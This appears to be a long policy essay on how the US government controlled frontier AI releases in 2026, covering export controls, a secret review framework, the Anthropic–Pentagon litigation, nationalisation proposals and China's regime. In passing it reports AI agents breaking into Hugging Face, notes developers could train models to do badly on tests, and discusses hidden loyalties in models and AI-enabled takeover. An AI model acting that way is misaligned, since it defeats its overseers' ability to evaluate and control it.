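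Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the directive protected hardly anyone, because an attacker could have used a different model. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but other researchers could repeat the comparison with models already on sale.

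On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways to get around those safeguards, staff, and computing power for research. Some of this continued older cooperation, but by the end of the dispute Anthropic had made firm promises to do things that the government's order had only invited.

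Officials who hear of a possible hole three days after a launch may be right to act before a full investigation. They could issue a temporary order that lapses after, say, two weeks unless they give written reasons and a court agrees. They would also need a standard for judging such holes, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a technique on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score very low on added ability.

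### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had not expected officials to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis* traces the restrictions to talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Even after OpenAI had told senior officials its plans, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called Sam Altman with a warning, which suggests that a developer could satisfy one part of the government and still be in trouble with another.

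OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had limited the launch at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The government agreed to a general release about twelve days later.

In August, Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing. He said that no single step created a licence, but that the export controls on Anthropic made every later request to a developer an implicit threat. Conner (2026) used the same description in October in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. The Center is a progressive think tank, but it has unlikely allies on this point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto involuntary approval regime, and Adam Thierer of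 the free-market R Street Institute also speaks of de facto licensing.

The description fits, since OpenAI waited for officials to agree before it made GPT-5.6 generally available. Anthropic had needed an actual licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed one for either model. Nobody knows what would happen to a developer that declined a review, and few would want to take that risk.

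The White House finished its framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes it based on accounts from people who attended the briefings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies take part in each review, which lasts 30 days. During that time, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it.

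This last rule is unusual because it restricts internal use, which American law otherwise leaves almost entirely to the company. But it would apply late, because officials encouraged developers to submit models as close to release as possible, and engineers may have used a model for months by then. Axios also reported in September that the framework has no process for telling the public about incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

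There is a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but that does not justify hiding the review procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining classified tests with a public measure of computing or ability, so that developers would at least know whether they face a review. Even companies that have seen the framework now rely largely on their memory of it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that most open-source developers were left out of the preview and that a coalition of left and right wants the text published. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

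Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. The UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. If such tests now need the US government's permission, the secret rules may have removed one of the few independent checks that already worked.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for a federal law in June. OpenAI released *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on the day of the executive order. Anthropic released its framework on 10 June, with an essay in which Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse an unsafe release, which the government did two days later.

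Under OpenAI's plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models. The table compares both plans with the existing framework.

| | Framework of August 2026 | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks | The most capable models, with thresholds still to be set | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, from developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |
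| Main dangers | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research that worsens these |
| Who tests | Several government agencies | CAISI | The developer and an independent evaluator, later perhaps an agency |
| Power to block | None on paper | None | Yes, on listed grounds |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days | Set by law; the developer may go ahead if CAISI is late | None for an ordinary release |
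| Appeal | None | None, as there is no block | Fast review by a court |

The two companies' answers on blocking differ less in practice than the Institute for Security and Technology suggests when it calls them sharply different. OpenAI's plan requires a government evaluation before each major release but gives nobody the power to act on a bad result. Under Anthropic's plan, an independent evaluator reviews a risk report that the developer publishes every six months, and a new model may be released between reports with only the developer's own documentation. An agency could respond to a problem by fining the developer, prohibiting its next release until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restricting a model already in use. A law that combined OpenAI's pre-release evaluations with Anthropic's enforcement powers would be closer to how regulators treat aircraft than either proposal is.

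Anthropic's proposal would protect it from another directive like June's. The proposed agency could act only on specific grounds, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. In one version, the agency would have to sue before imposing anything. Rivals would also have to pay for tests that Anthropic already runs. But the proposal would also cost Anthropic money, because it would let states keep their own laws unless Congress passes something at least as strict as the proposal, and it doesn't ask for immunity in return for compliance.

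Under OpenAI's plan, the company would still decide whether to release its models. Congress would replace state laws on the same risks with a single set of rules. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, which would shut some competitors out of a large market. OpenAI writes that democratic governments, not private companies, must ultimately set the rules. That is hard to reconcile with letting a developer release a model that the government has just found dangerous.

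Its plan would still change a developer's incentives. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, so it could no longer hope that nobody would discover a fault. That might be enough to make it fix a fault that would drive away customers, but not a dangerous ability that customers like.

### Favouritism, speech and the lead over China

An official who can block a release can use that power to reward friends. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or holds back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of Claude when it issued the June directive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that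 the model did not seriously frighten officials and that they were punishing the company.

Hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation, because two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI, a company it was on better terms with. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But OpenAI kept about 20 customers for its new model while Anthropic kept none, and without written reasons nobody can tell how much of this difference the models justified. A rule of equal treatment does little unless a court can compare the government's reasons in the two cases.

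Favouritism can also be unintended. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative think tank AEI, warns that licensing may come to protect established companies from competition. Anthropic's thresholds would partly address this by exempting small companies. But a newcomer that spends $1 billion on research would be covered even before it has any customers.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that officials could use this power to influence speech. A developer earns nothing from a new model until the government consents, so officials could ask for concessions unrelated to safety, such as changes to how the model discusses politics. The Trump administration has already issued an order against "woke AI". The best response is to allow refusals only for a short list of physical dangers and to publish every condition. The list alone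 would not stop an official from making a demand privately, and a company eager to launch might well agree and say nothing.

RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the American restrictions threaten to hand Chinese developers a victory. A fixed delay would do less damage than this suggests. If American models are six months ahead and every release waits an extra 30 days, the lead falls to five months and stays there, because each later release moves back by the same amount. Unpredictable withdrawals could do more damage. A foreign business that lost Fable 5 overnight might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that it can download and nobody can switch off.

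The framework does nothing about such models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that developers cooperate to stay in the government's good graces, which China does not care about. Requiring approval only for American models therefore offers protection only until an open-weight model reaches the same ability. A few months can still be valuable if banks, hospitals and software companies use the time to find and fix their own weaknesses. This is the best argument for releasing a model to selected defenders first, but it depends on choosing defenders who need the time.

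### What American law allows

A president acting alone cannot create a licensing system for AI models. Just Security, a legal site, argued in June that a permit system would need a basis in an existing or new statute, and that the courts would otherwise block it immediately. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) considered the order's framework useful but wanted it to be mandatory, which would require Congress to act.

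Export controls offered a way around this problem because they rest on a statute. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary judicial review of agencies. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution, but it would be suing the department whose goodwill it needs for its next release, and Anthropic chose to negotiate instead.

New legislation would have to be precise. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to have clear authority from Congress before deciding questions of vast economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. A statute that merely told an agency to keep AI safe would probably not support a power to block releases, but it would have a much better chance if it named the dangers, the thresholds and the remedies.

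The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, may impose further limits. American courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. In 1965, in *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films. It held that a censor must decide quickly and, to prevent a showing, must go to court and carry the burden of proof. In the 1990s, researchers used similar arguments against export licences for encryption software, and one federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech.

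Weights are harder to classify because people don't read them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether they are speech and recommends building the protections into any licensing system regardless. This would have few drawbacks, because the safeguards in *Freedman* are also a sensible guard against slow or arbitrary officials. Anthropic's version in which the agency must sue already has similar safeguards.

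The question matters most for open-weight models, because publishing weights looks more like publishing a book than running a paid service does. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also notes a practical limit. Developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Approval before release is therefore hardest to require for the models where it would matter most.

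### China's registration system

Since 2023, China has reviewed AI services before their public launch. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* require providers to register and undergo a security assessment if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes every general chatbot. The James Madison Institute argues that registration has become licensing and that the government can now veto both the products people use and the content those products may produce.

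The checks mainly concern content. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with text that threatens the state or contradicts "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of acceptable questions, some of them about China's history and political system, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse every political question.

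Companies still decide what to train and how to use it internally, because the measures exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China. The required tests also reveal little about whether a model could break into computers or evade its developer's control. A Chinese model could therefore pass the review and still alarm the NSA, and Chinese regulators could bar the public release of an American model that had satisfied the NSA.

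China publishes its tests, including the pass marks, although officials have discretion in applying them. In this respect, a Chinese start-up has a better idea than an American one of what its government will require. The system may soon cover more, since China's economic planning agency promised in November 2026 to speed up legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng.

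### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Several bills from the outgoing Congress could serve as a starting point, but members would have to reintroduce them because they lapse when that Congress ends. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act combines transparency rules with independent audits and security tests. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

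*The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House draft from July 2026, would treat any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident. Unlike California's law, it would not require a death or injury, so it could have covered the agents that entered Hugging Face.

Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. These limits would apply whatever legal authority the president used, so the president could not avoid them by using export controls. The override would be the weakest of the three limits because, under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can reverse such an action only by passing a law, which the same president could veto.

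The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, considers strong legislation much more likely than before. But any bill still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. He might sign a bill that confirmed his power to block models, but would have less reason to sign one that let judges review how he used it. Committees can demand documents without his signature, so the new majority may start by subpoenaing the framework.

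## Giving a government control through contracts or ownership

An approval regime mainly governs a model's release. A government that buys a model, orders a company to supply it or owns the company can also influence earlier decisions, such as which models to train and how to use them internally. In 2026 the US government used or threatened several such measures against Anthropic, and some writers want it to take over the leading AI companies.

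### Five measures, from weakest to strongest

| Measure | Decisions that move to the state | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase terms | Testing, and sometimes training, of the version the government buys | The supplier may refuse |
| Security designation | None formally, though the threat may change what a developer trains or permits | The government loses the product, and other suppliers become wary |
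| Compulsory order | To whom to release a model, and perhaps what to train | Lawsuits and reluctant staff |
| Minority public stake | None, unless the shares carry special rights | The price, and a government that profits from sales it should regulate |
| Full nationalisation | All six | Compensation, loss of staff and no independent check |

A government could use purchase terms to gain some say over disclosure without a new law, by refusing to buy from any developer that does not report faults within a few days or give an outside evaluator access. But its leverage depends on how much the developer needs the sale. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, an amount the company took in about every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

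### The two limits Anthropic kept

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic later trained special versions for them. After vetting the company for 18 months, the Pentagon cleared it for top-secret work. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and fire without a human decision.

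In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from them. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

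Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's abilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

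The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told the military's contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including any unrelated to defence. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

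Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But nobody disputed in court that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic therefore had only the contract to enforce the two limits.

The Pentagon had a better complaint about how exceptions would work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

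### Two courts and two laws

The designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two different courts. It filed in both on 9 March, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The table compares the courts' final rulings.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
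| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |

The difference in wording explains part of the conflict. An American company with a top-secret clearance is clearly a "person" but is hard to call an "adversary". The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on the fact that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

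The judges in Washington disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intentions. The act covers anyone who may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a trade association for technology companies, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as merely arranging or controlling something skilfully, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary while Congress's words described different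 threats.

The rulings conflict most directly over free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that the Pentagon had kept buying from Anthropic during the years it campaigned for limits on AI, and acted only when negotiations broke down. The majority therefore attributed the designation to the contract dispute rather than the campaigning. The California court instead pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger, and that officials kept negotiating with it afterwards.

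Both arguments are partly right. The failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why a company that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's announcement required. The Washington court reviewed only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

The government retreated from the broader ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley, government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under that designation, contractors could also use it as a general tool for writing military software.

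### Where the dispute stands

The exclusion continued after the California ruling because the designation under the other law remained in force. A week after the ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The September decision upheld that designation.

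On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In mid-November the case was still open and the exclusion was still in force.

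Despite Anthropic's exclusion, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using Mythos, the company's most capable model, by April 2026. The government would probably not have given the model to the agency that guards its secrets if it truly feared sabotage.

### May a supplier limit an elected government?

The government's best argument is that it is publicly accountable for a war. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can constrain one, but Amodei is unelected. A company that sells missiles does not choose their targets. If a handful of developers all adopted the same limit, they would in effect be making law for the armed forces without a legislative vote. The government may also reasonably worry about limits it cannot see, since a model trained to follow its developer's principles might refuse an order at a critical moment.

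The supplier's best argument is that it is only declining to sell something. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government can simply not buy a model that does not meet its needs. The supplier also knows better than its customer where the product fails, and it can set limits for that reason without taking over the customer's decisions, as an aircraft maker does when it sets a maximum altitude for an air force's planes. A limit on surveillance may be most useful where the law is out of date, because a promise to stay within the law then permits too much.

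A supplier should be able to set limits if it states them in writing before the sale and keeps no power to decide during an operation. The customer can then test the product, read the terms and choose whether to buy. Anthropic's two prohibitions met this standard, but approving exceptions by telephone would not. If the government dislikes the terms, the fair response is to buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers.

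The answer is harder if only one company can supply what a country needs to defend itself. Its refusal would decide the matter for the whole country, and a legislature should decide whether to override it. That was not the case in this dispute, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Whether or not he was right, one company's limit does little if its rivals will sell without it, and only a law could forbid the use of every company's models for mass surveillance.

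### Ordering a company to supply its model

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. This could give the government some control over the release of AI systems, because a developer could no longer refuse to serve the military. It might also free computing power for government work during an emergency.

The act is less suited to what Hegseth threatened. It mainly helps the government get goods that a company already makes, and the rules for such orders let a supplier turn down a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were among those terms. To have a model retrained to remove its refusals, the Pentagon would have had to convince a court that the act covers a product that does not yet exist.

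Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped this threat by 27 February in favour of the designation. Lawfare accepted that there were some real concerns about supplier reliability with Claude. An order under the act would at least have been consistent with the Pentagon's claim that it needed the model. The designation hurt Anthropic without giving the Pentagon anything, but it may have shown other suppliers what could happen if they refused.

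Compulsory orders also work badly over time, because a state can order a company to deliver its current model but needs willing engineers to build later ones.

### Control without ownership

Soft nationalisation means government control of a company through contracts, export rules and pressure, without taking ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this is already under way in the United States and is likely to advance in three stages. The government first gains visibility through reports and tests. Then it sets conditions on what the companies may do, for instance by restricting who may use a model. Finally, it ties the companies into its operations through classified projects, dependence on military contracts and priority access to chips and power.

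All three stages had begun by the end of 2026. Developers showed their models to the government before release, the June export directive restricted who could use two models, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly worked with the National Security Agency. These steps mostly affected release and the government's own use of models. They gave the government very little authority over training or developers' ordinary internal use, where the developers' knowledge puts them at the greatest advantage.

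The Cairo Review lists four events that might push Washington further:

- a model that clearly crosses a dangerous threshold, such as greatly lowering the barriers to biological engineering
- a major training run or release that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a Chinese breakthrough

A takeover would still raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and the constitution, so, according to the article, the companies are more likely to stay privately owned under special rules like those for arms manufacturers.

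This arrangement appeals to governments because they get much of what they want without buying or managing the companies. But holding anyone responsible for it is difficult. When officials combine a contract, a threat and a phone call, a court may find no single decision to review. Amazon's role in the Fable 5 episode also shows how cloud companies can become unofficial regulators, since they host the models and can take their concerns straight to the White House, though they may compete with the developers they report.

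### A public share of the profits

A government could also own part of a developer. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. The US government already owns part of the chip maker Intel, and India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI, which has received public support. Kalash argues that a limited stake would let citizens share in the gains from AI and give unpopular companies more legitimacy.

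At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each person in the United States. The stake would give a government little control, because shareholders with 5% of the votes cannot choose the directors, let alone decide when to stop a training run.

But even a small stake could make the government less willing to use its other powers. If holding back a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public would lose about $4.3 billion on its shares. Officials might hesitate to order such a delay, especially if the shares paid for popular programmes. Kalash recognises this conflict and wants an independent fund to hold the shares, with few or no votes. He also wants the terms to rule out any exemption from product liability or competition law, and any automatic rescue if the company fails. These safeguards make sense, but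 a stake held on these terms would share profits without moving any of the six decisions to the state.

The special rights attached to a government's stake in a company matter much more than the stake's size. In 2025 the US government obtained a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto publishing a model's weights or releasing a model that had failed a test. This would transfer real power to the government, but it would have the same defects as a licence without published criteria unless the company's charter listed the grounds for a veto.

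### Turning companies into public laboratories

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose full public ownership, but only if the companies fail financially. They think such a failure is plausible because a frontier model loses its value within months and cheap or free competitors are close behind. Congress would oversee the research as it does the national laboratories. Local or regional bodies would run the data centres like public water or electricity utilities.

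The state would then hold all six decisions. It could choose useful research over a race to replace human workers, and end the expensive duplication of rival companies training similar models. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. Such a laboratory would also have no shareholders to disappoint if it delayed a release.

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for nationalization without waiting for a failure. Ackerman argues that the handful of men who control AI cannot be trusted with a weapon of mass destruction, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building something lethal or exaggerating to raise money. Outsiders do know too little, but inspectors could address this without state ownership, and a secret government laboratory might leave the public knowing even less.

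### What a takeover would cost

The takings clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market price, when it takes private property for public use. OpenAI and Anthropic were together valued at about $1.8 trillion in the spring of 2026, roughly nine times the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress spends on research and development each year. A president could not bypass Congress either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, even during the Korean War.

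The clause rarely requires payment for regulation that leaves the owner in possession. A government can therefore gain control fairly cheaply, while ownership is very expensive, which pushes it towards soft nationalisation.

Schneier and Sanders's proposal largely avoids this problem because it assumes that the company has failed, so its shares would be worth little. The running costs would remain, however. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. Unless its customers kept paying, continuing this one company's work would take about a fifth of the federal research budget. Anthropic's revenue was also still growing quickly, so it did not look close to failure.

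Losing the staff might be worse than the expense. Schneier and Sanders want to match pay to civil service levels and let anyone who objects leave. The ordinary federal pay scale ends at about $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI researchers earn. If models lose their value within months, as they argue, a state that kept the weights but lost the researchers would soon own an outdated model. The researchers might be working for a competitor by then, perhaps in another country.

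A public laboratory could pay more. Contractors run 16 of the US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, and the scientists they employ are not civil servants. Higher pay would keep more of the staff, but not those who object to working for the government.

China has the same problem, even though it could force its companies to cooperate far more easily. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will steer its developers through rules, state customers and access to computing rather than nationalise them, because a nationalised laboratory that lost its best people could fall behind even with plenty of chips.

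Government ownership would remove shareholders' interest in speed but not the government's own. A state could also use secrecy laws, which companies don't have, to hide accidents, and it would be inspecting itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it was too lenient towards the industry. A public AI laboratory would therefore need an independent regulator as much as a private one does, with inspectors cleared to see its secrets and the power to stop its work.

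### A company that outgrows governments

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) explains how a private developer could become too powerful for any state to control. The leading companies are now only a few months apart, so their models are similar. But once AI does most AI research, progress may become so fast that a few months make an enormous difference. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in November, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old rate. At ten times the old rate, it would equal two and a half years.

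The leading company's AI might then be so much better that no other company's AI could defend anyone against it, so police forces and armies would depend on that company. If it had trained its models to obey its chief executive, Cotra writes, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. The company could also keep its best model for itself and use it to design weapons.

Cotra considers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. This would prevent a secret lead, but it would also give criminals access to dangerous abilities before anyone had time to fix the systems those abilities threaten. The other remedy Cotra considers, giving early access to several public bodies and selected defenders, would be safer, although the company would no longer be the only one deciding who gets it.

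Her other remedy would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise. Both remedies need an outsider to check compliance. The second would also leave a model free to do harm that the law allows, which was Amodei's objection to "all lawful uses" in the case of surveillance.

### Officials who no longer need anyone's help

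Nationalisation would stop a company from becoming more powerful than the state, but it could give the same power to a few officials. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed help from people such as soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom might refuse. AI could do much of their work, and it would not refuse if its training had made it loyal to one person.

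Davidson and colleagues identify three main sources of danger. A leader might replace human staff with AI systems that openly obey only him. Someone might secretly build a hidden loyalty into a model that others trust. Or a small group might have exclusive access to abilities such as planning, hacking or designing weapons. A company's chief executive could exploit any of these as well as a president could, but a president already has an army and a legal claim to obedience.

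In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's two prohibitions covered the uses that would be most valuable to an official trying to escape the usual checks. Autonomous weapons could reduce the need for soldiers who might disobey, and mass surveillance could help a government find its opponents before they organise. But a company strong enough to enforce such prohibitions against any government would itself be the danger that Cotra describes.

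Moving control between a company and the government does not solve this problem. It is safer to prevent either a chief executive or a president from changing a model's instructions or training alone. Such changes could require approval from several people at different institutions, and outside evaluators could search models for hidden loyalties. A military model could refuse plainly illegal orders, as soldiers must. Congress, rather than the supplier, would decide on these refusals, so the government would know of them in advance.

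### One national project or several rivals

Some advocates of state control would go beyond owning individual companies and merge the leading American developers into a single project, which would end the race between them. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of the effect. In that model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its aversion to losing.

Suppose the best American team leads the second American team by 0.05 and the best Chinese team by 0.2. Each team's aversion to losing is 0.5, and merging does not make the American teams more capable.

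| Situation | Lead | Aversion to losing | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate American teams | 0.05 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Merged American project | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Merged project, with both countries more afraid of losing | 0.2 | 1 | 80% |
| The same, after China pools its own teams and catches up | 0.05 | 1 | 95% |

The merger helps a good deal if China does not react, but Beijing would probably see a national project as a military one. The Cairo Review warns that the closer American companies come to their government, the more each side will feel threatened and tighten control over its own developers. If China responded with a project of its own, the merger could leave everyone worse off.

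The benefit of a merger also depends on how much American companies mind losing to each other. If they minded only a little, say 0.1, the race with China would already limit the leader's safety, and a merger would not improve it.

Rivals are more useful against abuse of power. If the leaders of each project had a 5% chance of trying to seize power, the chance that at least one of three independent projects would try is about 14%. But the other two might expose or resist the attempt with AI of similar ability. They would have to defeat about 65% of such attempts for three projects to be as safe as a single project that nobody could resist. Their ability to do so depends on how close the projects are to each other, and Cotra points out that a close race leaves less time to make AI safe.

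A merger's effect on security against theft is also uncertain. A single project has fewer buildings and staff to protect, but a spy who got in would find everything in one place. A merger would remove some of the checks described earlier. Evaluators could no longer compare different developers' faults, an engineer who resigned in protest would have no competitor to join, and no other company could discover a fault in its own models and warn the project.

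A single project would make most sense if a catastrophic accident were close, a merger gave the leader much more time, and the rival country were willing to accept the merger. Without the rival's agreement, a government could get part of the benefit by making several companies meet the same safety requirements while keeping them separate enough to watch one another.

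## Acting through a bloc or a treaty

A government has no authority over AI developers abroad, even if it owns every AI company on its soil. It can still make many decisions well by itself, such as which models its ministries buy, how to inspect the data centres on its territory and whether to let a hosted model into its market. It needs the cooperation of other states when the result depends on what happens beyond its borders.

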